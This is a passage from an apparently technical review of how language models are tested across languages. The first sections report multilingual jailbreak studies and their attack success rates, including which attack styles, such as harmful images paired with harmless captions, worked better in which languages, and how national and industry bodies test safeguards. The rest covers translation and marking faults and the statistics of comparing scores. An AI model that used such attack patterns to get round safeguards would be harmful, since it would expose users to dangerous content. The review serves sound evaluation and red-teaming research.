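Misreading is less likely to be the main problem when both languages have plenty of training text. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish using 363 human-translated harmful scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

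| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, so the raters could account for some of the difference in scores. But leniency alone among the Spanish-speaking raters should have lowered every model's rate, and Qwen Omni's rose. A developer who chose between these two models using only the English results would pick the one that did slightly worse in Spanish.

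Attacks that relied on persuasive wording worked less well in Spanish than in English, while those that paired a harmful image with a harmless caption worked better. Only 63 of the 363 scenarios used such a pairing, and prompts with images succeeded less often overall in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (26.7%).

Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training based on English feedback, which makes models sensitive to English rhetoric. This explanation doesn't fit the result well, because weaker safety training in Spanish should make persuasive attacks work better there, not worse. A simpler possibility is that translation weakens persuasion but not pictures. The researchers argue that a cultural mismatch would have weakened all attacks equally, but there is no reason why it should, and they concede that they can't fully rule out translation effects specific to one technique.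 The raters also marked outright refusals, but the study doesn't establish whether refusal rates differed between languages, so we can't tell how many of the failed Spanish attacks the models refused.

### Harm in the image or in the text

Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on *Lingua-SafetyBench*, a benchmark of 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. The benchmark groups the pairs by where the harmful content is. In about half, most of the harm is in the image and the question is fairly innocuous, while in the rest the text is harmful and the image is neutral.

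When the harm was in the image, the average attack success rate was higher in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight languages (31.7%). When the harm was in the text, the rate was lower in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the others (47.9%). Shi and colleagues suggest that outside English and Chinese, models often fail to grasp harmful images, but they understand harmful text and have had less safety training on it. The eight other languages include French, German and Spanish, so the grouping is weak evidence about languages such as Swahili.

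The averages hide a change between generations of Qwen models.

| Models | Harm in image: English and Chinese | Harm in image: other languages | Harm in text: English and Chinese | Harm in text: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 35.7 |

With harmful images, Qwen2-VL looked almost 8 points safer in the other languages than in English and Chinese, but Qwen3-VL was 3 points less safe in them. One would expect this if newer models read the other languages better but their safety training hasn't kept up. With harmful text, every generation was safer than the last in both groups of languages, but the gap between the groups grew from 2.5 to 11.9 points.

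Shi and colleagues didn't measure comprehension for each request, so the role of misreading remains an inference. They also suspect misreading in Norwegian, which had one of the two lowest attack success rates, along with English. Their image results could help test this, because a third of the harmful images contain no words. If unreadable text explains the lower rates outside English and Chinese, the gap should be smaller for these images.

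### What official and industry bodies recommend

National AI safety institutes, led by those of Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported the test in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

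The institutes measured the share of acceptable responses, which had to be relevant as well as safe. An off-topic answer should therefore fail, though it would pass under a plain attack success rate. Safeguards outside English were slightly weaker, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili), and Vij and colleagues warn that such responses can prevent a meaningful safety evaluation. During the work, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither verdict.

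People and an automated judge both graded the responses, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed. Vij and colleagues consider the automated judge a promising baseline but want human oversight, especially for mixed responses. In Malay and Telugu, for example, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. Each language had one main run and few annotators, so small differences between languages may not be reliable.

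The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that the automated judge's ratings differed most from people's in Japanese and Telugu. It recommends validating automated judges separately in each language, having native speakers with expertise in the risk write and grade the tests, and including images and audio. It also advises developers to report results by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of as one overall score.

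The brief also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a hosted service may add filters that block requests before the model sees them. With open weights, a tester can do this by running the model without the filters. For the most dangerous subjects, the brief calls for tests that measure how much a model adds to what a user could already do. If the model answers in gibberish, such a test would correctly record no help, but it wouldn't show whether the model would have refused a request it understood. The brief doesn't list comprehension among the results to report, but Nawal and colleagues' check would measure it with one extra prompt per request.

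## Do versions in different languages amount to the same test?

On MGSM, the set of 250 school problems in English and ten other languages, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced this odd result to faults in the problems and in the program that marked the answers. After they corrected both, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English.

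A language gap can therefore come from faults in the test, whether in the problems, the conditions under which the model answers, or the marking. Most such faults make the gap look larger than it is, but some hide it.

### Mistranslated problems

One MGSM problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts. The German version asks how many are, so a model that answers the German question correctly is marked wrong. In another problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the German version applies the discount to each additional glass. Four glasses at $5 would cost $16 under the English rule and $14 under the German one. Professional translators produced these versions, so human translation doesn't rule out such errors.

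In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much translation errors lower scores. They used machine translations of three benchmarks into European languages, including GSM8K, the English source of MGSM. Language models marked the translation errors, and eight models answered the questions in both English and translation. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one marked error, after allowing for whether the model solved the English original. GPT-5.2 found an error in 63% of cases, which implies that scores on the translations were about 4 points too low overall.

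This is a correlation, and a sentence that is hard to translate may also be hard for a model to understand even when translated perfectly. The error marking was also rough, since even GPT-5.2, which matched professional translators best, had an F1 score of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, some of the translation errors clearly make a problem unsolvable. In one Slovenian problem, feet became metres, which invalidated the calculation.

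Removing the estimated effect of the translation errors hardly changed the ranking of the models. A tester can therefore tolerate some bad translations when comparing two models in Slovenian, but those translations distort the gap between Slovenian and English scores.

A mistranslation can also go unnoticed because models solve the problem anyway. The German version of one MGSM problem says Thursday where the English says Tuesday, and most models inferred the intended meaning. A model that answered the German text as written would have scored lower.

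To catch translation errors, a fluent reader should compare the two versions, starting with problems that models solve in English but fail in translation. If the tester corrects only those, the score gap between the versions will tend to shrink, because translations that accidentally made a problem easier go unreviewed. The reader should therefore also check a random sample of the problems that the models solved.

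### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording

Some errors are in the original English. In one MGSM problem, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah earns, and both salaries later rise by 40%. The answer key gives their new total as $95,200, but that is correct only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. Following the text gives about $99,077. A faithful translation keeps the mistake, so the problem has the same flaw in every language and the gap between their scores doesn't change. If a translator fixes the mistake without saying so, the translated version becomes easier than the original.

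Ambiguous wording can widen or narrow the gap between languages. In another problem, Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday and "2 times more" on Tuesday, which could mean 50 or 75. A translator may have to pick one meaning. If that meaning matches the answer key, the translation is easier than the English. If it doesn't, a model that reads the translation correctly will be marked wrong.

Peter and colleagues changed the wording of 22 of the 250 English problems to remove such doubts. It is best to do this before translation, so that all the translators start from the same meaning.

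### Problems that models have seen before

A public maths problem probably appears more often in training data in English than in Swahili. If a model has memorised the English answer, its English score rises and the gap between the two languages widens, even if it reasons equally well in both. Memorisation can also narrow the gap, when a model recognises a badly translated problem and reproduces the answer.

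Changing the numbers in both versions reduces the effect of memorization, as does using problems written after the model's training. For example, *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* tested its models on a Kangaroo competition exam from early April 2025. The results were close to those on earlier exams, which suggests that memorization played a limited part, at least in that competition.

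### Different problems in each country

The same study also tested models on versions that weren't translations of each other. It used 2014 to 2024 Kangaroo papers from Australia, France, Spain and the Valencian Community to test models in English, French, Spanish and Catalan. In each table cell, the first figure is accuracy on problems with images and the second is accuracy on problems without them.

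| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Pixtral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 / 55.7 | 43.2 / 72.5 | 36.6 / 71.1 | 30.2 / 50.3 |
| French | 25.3 / 65.0 | 39.4 / 72.3 | 35.4 / 70.1 | 24.7 / 45.2 |
| Spanish | 40.6 / 62.3 | 47.3 / 76.2 | 40.0 / 68.2 | 25.5 / 36.8 |
| Catalan | 40.1 / 66.3 | 44.7 / 75.7 | 44.9 / 71.4 | 30.7 / 40.1 |

The English papers start with children aged six to eight, the French ones at ten and the Spanish and Catalan ones at twelve, and each country also chooses its own problems. GPT-4o scores about 10 points higher in Catalan than in English on both kinds of problem, but that gap may reflect these differences between the tests.

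We can't tell which way this biases the comparison. In M3Kang, the Kangaroo test in 108 languages, Torres-Camps and colleagues found that most models did better on figure problems for older pupils than on those for younger ones, but that accuracy on text-only problems tended to fall with age level. Since the English papers are for younger pupils, English scores should be lower on problems with images and higher on problems without them. Yet on problems without images, GPT-4o scores lowest in English.

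The study acknowledges that the models faced different questions in each language, but its abstract still lists variation across languages as a finding. Comparisons between models are still useful because all of them were given the same questions within each language. On problems without images, Pixtral Large trails GPT-4o by 5 points in English and by 26 in Catalan. This suggests that Pixtral is weak in Catalan, unless the Catalan questions contain more of the mathematics it is bad at. To measure a language gap, a tester could use problems that two countries both chose, or translate a single set.

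### Filtering bad translations can make the sets unequal

M3Kang translates one set of 1,747 problems. Checking every translation by hand would have been impractical, so Torres-Camps and colleagues used back-translation. Up to four translation models turned each translated problem back into English, and chrF++ measured how much each result overlapped with the original in short sequences of letters and words. The researchers discarded a problem if its highest score was below 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1.

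The threshold comes from a separate set of texts with human translations. A chrF++ of 0.5 against a human translation was their mark of an acceptable one, a choice they call arbitrary. These scores were typically about 0.8 times the back-translation scores, so the threshold became

$$\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

People then rated 140 translations in Spanish, French, Korean and Basque. Their ratings correlated with the filter's scores at 0.73 to 0.87, and the filter passed very few bad translations. But none of these languages is in M3Kang's low-resource group, so the filter may work less well in Tsonga.

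The filter is also better at catching garbled text than a changed meaning. If "How many girls are not in the girl scout?" comes back without the "not", the question still shares nearly all its letters and words with the original, so the filter would let it through.

Discarding problems also makes the versions harder to compare, because different languages lose different ones. Of the 1,747 problems, 1,575 remained in Swahili, 1,124 in Japanese, 713 in Tsonga and 410 in Lingala. If long, difficult problems are also the hardest to translate, the remaining sets are easier than the English one.

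Suppose a test has 600 easy problems and 400 hard ones, and a model solves 70% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones in every language. It scores 50% in English. If the filter removes half of the hard problems in Lingala, the model scores 57.5% there and appears to reason better than in English. The same effect could hide a real gap of 7 points.

Torres-Camps and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's English accuracy on each language's surviving problems with its English accuracy on the full set. For the most capable models, the two differed significantly for Lingala, Tsonga, Estonian and Lithuanian, so they left these four out of comparisons between individual languages. It is unclear whether they also left them out of the low-resource average. If they did, that average covers only Afrikaans, Swahili and Maltese.

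For the other languages they treat the sets as equivalent, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two sets are equally hard. It would be safer to compare the Swahili score with the English score on the same 1,575 problems. Comparing many languages at once is harder, because only problems that survive in all of them count. If each of twelve languages loses a random tenth of the problems, only

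$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

of the set is left, or about 490 problems.

### Instructions and output limits

Even when the problems are identical, the instructions can differ. Some of M3Kang's translated prompts contain mistakes. The Spanish one has the English "or" in its list of answer letters, and the Swahili one opens with "to analyse" where the English has a command. The Swahili instructions that Peter and colleagues took from a public MGSM setup on Kaggle still contain the English word "integer". A bad instruction does more damage than a bad problem because it recurs in every prompt, and it would lower the score only in that language, though strong models are probably not much affected by mistakes like these.

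English instructions avoid translation errors, but they may lead the model to reason in English and score higher. That would hide a performance gap that users who write only in Swahili would experience. A fluent speaker can check a single translated instruction in a few minutes, and the tester can then run the test with both the English and translated versions.

The same token limit may also allow less reasoning in some languages than in others. Suppose the limit is 12,000 tokens and a solution takes 10,000 in English. If the model splits Kazakh into smaller pieces, the same solution might take 15,000 tokens in Kazakh. The English run finishes, but the Kazakh run stops before the answer and counts as a failure, even if every step so far is right. This widens the gap between the languages, especially on hard problems with long solutions. The effect is smaller if the model reasons in English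 about the Kazakh question, because only the question and the final explanation take more tokens.

To find out how much the limit matters, the tester should count the outputs that reach it in each language, then rerun them with a higher one. If the model now finishes with the right answer, the limit caused the failure. If it keeps repeating the same step, the failure is real. When a high limit is too expensive, the tester can scale it to the language. If parallel texts take 1.5 times as many tokens in Kazakh as in English, a limit of 18,000 would match the 12,000 for English. (An app with a fixed limit will still fail its Kazakh users, so the original result is worth reporting, but not as weak reasoning.)

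### What does "1.250" mean?

In German, "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty, but in English it means one and a quarter. Kaggle's marking program for MGSM follows the English convention. It deletes commas, treats a dot as a decimal point and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal, so it turns "1.250" into 1.25 and marks a correct German answer wrong.

The replacement by Peter and colleagues drops a final ",00" or ".00", then deletes all remaining dots, commas and spaces. The table shows the result each program gives for some possible outputs.

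| Output | Intended value | Kaggle's program | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (English) | 1250 | 1250 | 1250 |
| 1.250 (German) | 1250 | 1.25 | 1250 |
| 1 250 (French) | 1250 | 250 | 1250 |
| 18,00 (German) | 18 | 1800 | 18 |
| 12,5 (German) | 12.5 | 125 | 125 |

The last row shows the replacement's weakness. It works on MGSM because every correct answer is a whole number, but it could still mark a wrong answer as right if a model answers 12.5 and the correct answer is 125. Peter and colleagues warn against using it on other tests without revision. A tester whose answers include decimals needs a program that follows each language's number format, and should check by hand any answer that would be correct under another convention.

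Other scripts cause a similar problem. In Bengali, a model may write the answer to the tank problem, 30, as "৩০". Gemma 3 27B often used Bengali numerals and scored 45.2% on the original Bengali problems. With the new marking, which converts the numerals, it scored 86.4% on the same problems, so almost all of its apparent weakness in Bengali came from the marking.

### Required formats and a score below chance

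Kaggle's program also searches for the word "Answer" in the language of the problem and returns nothing if it can't find it. A model that solves a Swahili problem but ends with "Answer: 30" instead of "Jibu: 30" gets no credit. Reasoning models often switch to English, so this requirement widens the gap. The replacement takes the last number in the output, which avoids the problem but may pick up the wrong number if the model adds a remark after its answer.

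A required format can make a model's score meaningless even in English. In M3Kang, Gemma-12B scored 18.8% on questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. The prompt asked for an answer in the form "A)", and the marking program recorded no answer if it found no letter in that form. Torres-Camps and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's failure to follow the format, but in the paper's conclusion they suggest limited training in reasoning instead.

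The format explanation is more convincing. Gemma 3 12B scored 94.4% on the original English MGSM, where it had to give a number. Those problems are easier and have no figures, but a model that does so well on them should at least beat guessing on M3Kang. A score of 18.8% could result if, for example, the program could read only 47% of the model's answers and 40% of those were right.

Format failures can even reverse a language gap. MoonDream, a small model with the same problem, scored 8.9% in English and 12.7% in low-resource languages such as Lingala. It probably produced a readable answer letter more often in those languages, rather than reasoning better in them.

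Testers should report the share of unreadable answers in each language and read a sample of them. For Gemma, a second prompt asking the model to restate its answer as a single letter might have allowed a comparison across languages.

### Automated judges

A program can't mark a proof by matching numbers, so testers often use another model. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judge models from 2024 or earlier on answers known to be correct. Across MGSM's ten translated versions, GPT-4o accepted 85% of these answers, Qwen-2.5 76%, Llama-3.3 64%, and Aya-Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, 56%.

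Some of those rejections may have been justified, because the judges saw the original MGSM, which contains translation errors. If a problem asks how many girls are in the scouts and the proposed answer is the number who are not, a good judge should reject it. But GPT-5 missed only about 6% of the original translated problems once the answer extraction was fixed, so faulty problems can explain only part of the 15% that GPT-4o rejected.

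The judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on the same answer in different languages. On MGSM, their agreement across languages was between 0.10 and 0.26 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa can be low even when almost all the verdicts are the same. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the correct answers, yet its kappa was 0.14. The acceptance rates are therefore easier to interpret, but they don't measure how often a judge would accept a wrong answer.

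Some evidence suggests that LLM judges can also be too lenient. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites work in which GPT-4 tended to score too high when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Such leniency would make the gap between languages look smaller than it is, while a judge that rejects correct Swahili answers would make it look larger.

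The survey found that 23 of the 33 papers had checked their judge against people or known answers in at least one language, but often the wrong one. One paper used a judge in five languages and checked it only in English, where judges are most reliable. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) adds that the method of prompting a judge also needs checking in each language. For maths, testers can usually avoid the issue by asking for a number and using a judge only for outputs that the marking program can't read. If they need a judge for proofs, they can test it in each language on correct proofs and proofs with deliberate errors, and count how many correct ones it rejects and how many flawed ones it accepts.

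### MGSM before and after correction

Peter and colleagues combined several of these remedies. When most strong models failed a translated problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate it, used Gemini to check that the facts were intact, and tested whether models could now solve it. If not, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English. They also replaced the marking program and published results for each change separately.

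| Model and language | Original | New marking only | New problems only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, French | 90.8 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bengali | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

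In French, marking errors lowered GPT-5's score about as much as errors in the problems did, but they didn't affect DeepSeek R1's score. The original test therefore put DeepSeek 11 points ahead, although the two models tie once both kinds of error are removed. Translation errors may lower all models' scores by about the same amount, as Thellmann and colleagues found, but a marking error affects only the models that write their answers in the form being mismarked.

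Correcting a test's translations can also make it necessary to correct the marking. Claude's Bengali score improved only when the problems and the marking changed together. The new translations may contain more Bengali numerals, which Claude then copied into its answers.

The next table gives the gap to English in points, before and after both corrections. A negative number means the model did better than in English.

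| Model | French | Japanese | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 17.6 → 1.2 | 6.4 → −0.4 | 3.2 → 0.4 | 5.2 → 0 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 10.4 → −0.4 | 8.0 → 0.4 | 3.2 → 0.4 | 5.2 → 1.2 | 5.6 → 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.6 → 0.8 | 5.6 → 1.2 | 7.2 → 3.6 | 10.4 → 4.8 | 4.8 → 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6 → 1.2 | 9.2 → 2.4 | 8.4 → 3.6 | 12.4 → 5.6 | 10.8 → 4.8 |
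| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2 → 2.0 | 10.8 → 4.4 | 15.2 → 4.8 | 9.2 → 1.6 | 22.0 → 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 → 2.0 | 12.8 → 6.8 | 53.2 → 8.8 | 12.8 → 6.4 | 12.0 → 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 → 4.0 | 13.2 → 9.6 | 20.4 → 11.6 | 11.2 → 6.8 | 13.2 → 12.0 |

Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap effectively disappears for the strongest models. Their corrections to the marking are solid, since a program that misreads French numbers is wrong. Their changes to the problems need more caution, because they kept rewriting problems until strong models could solve them, which partly builds those models' near-perfect scores into the method. By their own classification, most changes clarified the wording, and fewer corrected wrong values. If a strong model misread a correct but complicated Telugu sentence, a simpler translation would have removed a genuine language failure from the test. The German examples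 show that many errors were real, but a fluent speaker would have to compare the old and new versions to tell how many.

### Which gaps remain?

The clearest gap left after correction is in gpt-oss-20b, which missed 47 of the 250 problems in Swahili and one in English. Bad translations can't explain this, because GPT-5 solved 98.4% of the same Swahili problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.2%. The marking could still be at fault if gpt-oss-20b ends its Swahili answers in an unusual way, which a tester could check by reading the 47 outputs. But a real weakness is more likely, because the model also did badly in Yoruba on OpenAI's translated exam.

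Both Gemma models also still have gaps of 6 to 12 points in Bengali, Telugu, Swahili and Japanese. Gemma 3 12B's gap in Thai grew slightly, from 6.4 to 7.6 points, because its English score improved more than its Thai score. The two DeepSeek models still have smaller gaps, the largest in Telugu. Before the corrections, most models appeared weak in French. The larger gaps that remain are mostly in languages with less training text, as one would expect if they come from the models and not the test.

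The corrected MGSM is too easy to settle the question for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solve nearly all of it, leaving little room for a gap between languages to appear. Harder tests such as MMATH and PolyMath leave more room, but errors like those corrected in MGSM could distort small differences. Correcting MGSM raised Swahili scores by 3 to 7 points and Thai scores by 2 to 5. Errors with effects of that size could account for DeepSeek-R1's 3-point gap in Thai on MMATH, but not for Qwen3-4B's 67-point gap in Swahili on PolyMath's easiest problems.

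## When does a difference in failure rates mean anything?

Suppose a tester has corrected the translations and the marking, so the Swahili problems match the English ones. A model solves 225 of 250 problems (90%) in English and 210 (84%) in Swahili. The 6-point gap could still be due to chance, because another set of problems, or a second run on the same set, would give slightly different scores.

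### The same problems in both languages

Since the problems are parallel, the tester can sort them by both results.

| | Solved in Swahili | Failed in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in English | 200 | 25 |
| Failed in English | 10 | 15 |

Only the 35 problems with different results affect the gap, which is (25 − 10)/250, or 6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar problems. The standard error then measures how much a result would typically vary from one sample to the next. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model solves problem *i* only in English, −1 if it solves it only in Swahili, and 0 otherwise. With *n* = 250 problems and an average difference of 0.06, the standard error of the gap is

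$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - 0.06)^2}{n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{35 - 250 \times 0.06^2}{250 \times 249}} \approx 0.0234$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from about 1.4 to 10.6 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the true gap could be anything from trivial to serious.

If the English and Swahili scores came from two separate sets of 250 problems, the tester would have to combine the standard errors of the two scores, which are 1.9 and 2.3 points:

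$$\sqrt{1.9^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 3.0$$

The interval would then run from 0.1 to 11.9 points. Pairing narrows it because a problem that is hard in English tends to be hard in Swahili too, and subtracting the paired scores cancels out that shared difficulty. Miller developed the method to compare two models on the same questions, but the calculation is the same for one model in two languages.

A reader can't calculate the paired interval from the two percentages alone, because it depends on how many problems the model fails in both languages. Suppose a model solves 90% of 250 problems in English and 84% in Swahili. If it never fails the same problem in both languages, it solves 40 problems only in English and 25 only in Swahili, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 12.3 points. If every problem it fails in English is also one it fails in Swahili, the interval runs from 3.1 to 8.9 points. Testers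 should therefore publish the result for each problem.

When few problems differ, an exact McNemar test is more reliable than this interval. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) uses it to compare outputs on matched prompts. If language made no difference, each of the 35 problems that failed in only one language would be equally likely to fail in either. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, would then occur about 1.7% of the time.

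The test also helps interpret Peter and colleagues' corrected MGSM results. GPT-5 missed one problem in English and four in Swahili. Even if the problem it missed in English is among those four, a three-to-nothing split would occur by chance a quarter of the time. But gpt-oss-20b missed one problem in English and 47 in Swahili, which chance can't plausibly explain.

A difference that chance could explain doesn't show that the failure rates are equal across languages, because the test may be too small to detect a gap. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 problems to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time. With results as variable as those in the Swahili example, a test of 250 problems would detect a gap of about 6.6 points 80% of the time, and would usually miss a 3-point gap.

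### Repeated samples and related questions

Scores vary partly because of which problems are in the test and partly because the model can answer the same problem differently each time. Sampling each problem several times reduces only the second kind of variation. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across problems. Compared with one sample per problem, two samples cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the tester needs more problems.

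The tester also has to average the samples for each problem before calculating the standard error. Treating five answers to each of 250 problems as 1,250 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow.

An average over ten languages of MGSM covers 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten versions each. For Anthropic models, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when he grouped the versions of each problem and 0.86 when he treated all the questions as independent. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. A seed's rewordings, photographs and recordings also belong in one group, because they are versions of the same problem.

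Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in the answers, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. At zero, a model may always solve a problem that it normally solves 60% of the time, and never solve one that it normally solves 40% of the time. The results then don't describe what users see at the normal temperature. Solve rates also differ more between problems, and sampling more answers to each problem can't reduce that variation.

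### Testing many languages at once

Suppose the tester compares ten languages with English in typed text, photographs and speech, for a total of 30 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the model has no real language gaps, the tester should still expect 1.5 false alarms. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

These comparisons aren't independent, because all ten languages in a modality are compared with the same English run. If the model does well in that run by chance, all ten will look worse. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one but leaves the expected number at 1.5. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated a smaller case in which four equally good models answered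 the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, each result has to be at or below about 0.17%. The 25-to-10 split, at 1.7%, is convincing if the tester had planned to test only typed Swahili, but not if typed Swahili was the most striking of 30 results. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It holds the strongest result to 5% divided by 30, the next to 5% divided by 29, and so on until a result misses its threshold.

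Such corrections can change a comparison's conclusions. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models seemed to differ before correction, and three did after it.

A red-teamer may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method for a first search. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results it flags. A few false alarms do little harm if the red-teamer will retest every flagged result on new problems. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* applies the method to 408 comparisons at once.

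All of these methods require counting every comparison made, including those not reported. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, corrects for all 36 pairs of nine models, although it highlights only the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. Likewise, a tester who tries 30 conditions and publishes the three worst has to correct for all 30.

The worst result of many also tends to look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 84% in each of ten languages, and the tester uses a different set of 250 problems in each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 80% on average. The usual confidence interval around that score doesn't account for the tester having picked it because it was the lowest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a developer picks the better of two nearly equal candidates. The 95% intervals then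 contained the true value as little as 90% of the time.

### How choosing problems can create a gap

The way a tester picks problems can also create a language gap. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every problem in every language, so its true language gap is zero. The tester runs 100 problems once in English, and the model solves 80. The tester then runs only the solved problems, or only the failed ones, in Swahili.

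| Problems kept | English, first run | Swahili | English, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 it solved | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| The 20 it failed | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The model appears to be 20 points worse in Swahili on the problems it solved in English, and 80 points better on those it failed. In both cases the tester has sorted the problems by the model's luck in the first English run, which doesn't carry over to the next run. The remedy is to run the selected problems again in English and compare only the new results with the Swahili ones.

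Careful red-teamers do select problems this way, keeping as seeds only those the model can solve in their original form. Stricter screening reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 60% of the time, in both languages. If the tester keeps every problem the model solves on a single attempt in English, Swahili will look 15 points worse. If the tester requires five correct answers out of five, the false gap shrinks to about 3 points.

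Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the model may still consistently do better in English on the selected problems. For example, a model might always solve half the problems in English but never in Swahili, and the other half in Swahili but never in English. The overall gap is zero, but if the tester keeps only the problems the model solved in English, fresh runs will show a gap of 100 points. That figure is correct for those problems but not for the whole set. To measure the overall gap, the tester has to choose problems without looking at the results in either language.

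Collecting more failures doesn't help either, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without correcting a biased estimate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with people's ratings of model responses. When responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample, the estimate of average satisfaction was still biased in larger samples, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

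### Problems chosen against one model

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B are each right 80% of the time on every problem. A tester collects problems that A failed once and gives them to B, which solves 80%. If the tester counts A's original failures, B scores 80% and A scores 0%. If the tester runs A again on the same problems, A also scores 80%.

But models also have lasting weaknesses, which red-teamers try to find. Suppose model A always fails 20 of 100 problems, model B always fails a different 20, and each always solves the other 80. On the problems a red-teamer finds by searching for A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, however often the red-teamer repeats the run. Searching for B's failures instead would reverse the ranking.

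*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that, in tests of language understanding, filtering the questions against one model changed how the others ranked. The filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the one used for filtering. On two of the tests, the strongest filters also pushed all the scores into a narrow range of about 35% to 45%, where a few answers could change the ranking.

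The effect matters especially for open-weight models because so many share a base. Problems that a tester finds by attacking Qwen will probably be harder for the thousands of models derived from it than for Llama or Gemma. These problems can still show whether the derivatives inherited the weakness. To rank models, the tester needs problems chosen without using any model's responses, or problems found through equally long searches against each model. The second kind of set would not allow a fair comparison with a model added later.

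### Guessing, ceilings and worst cases

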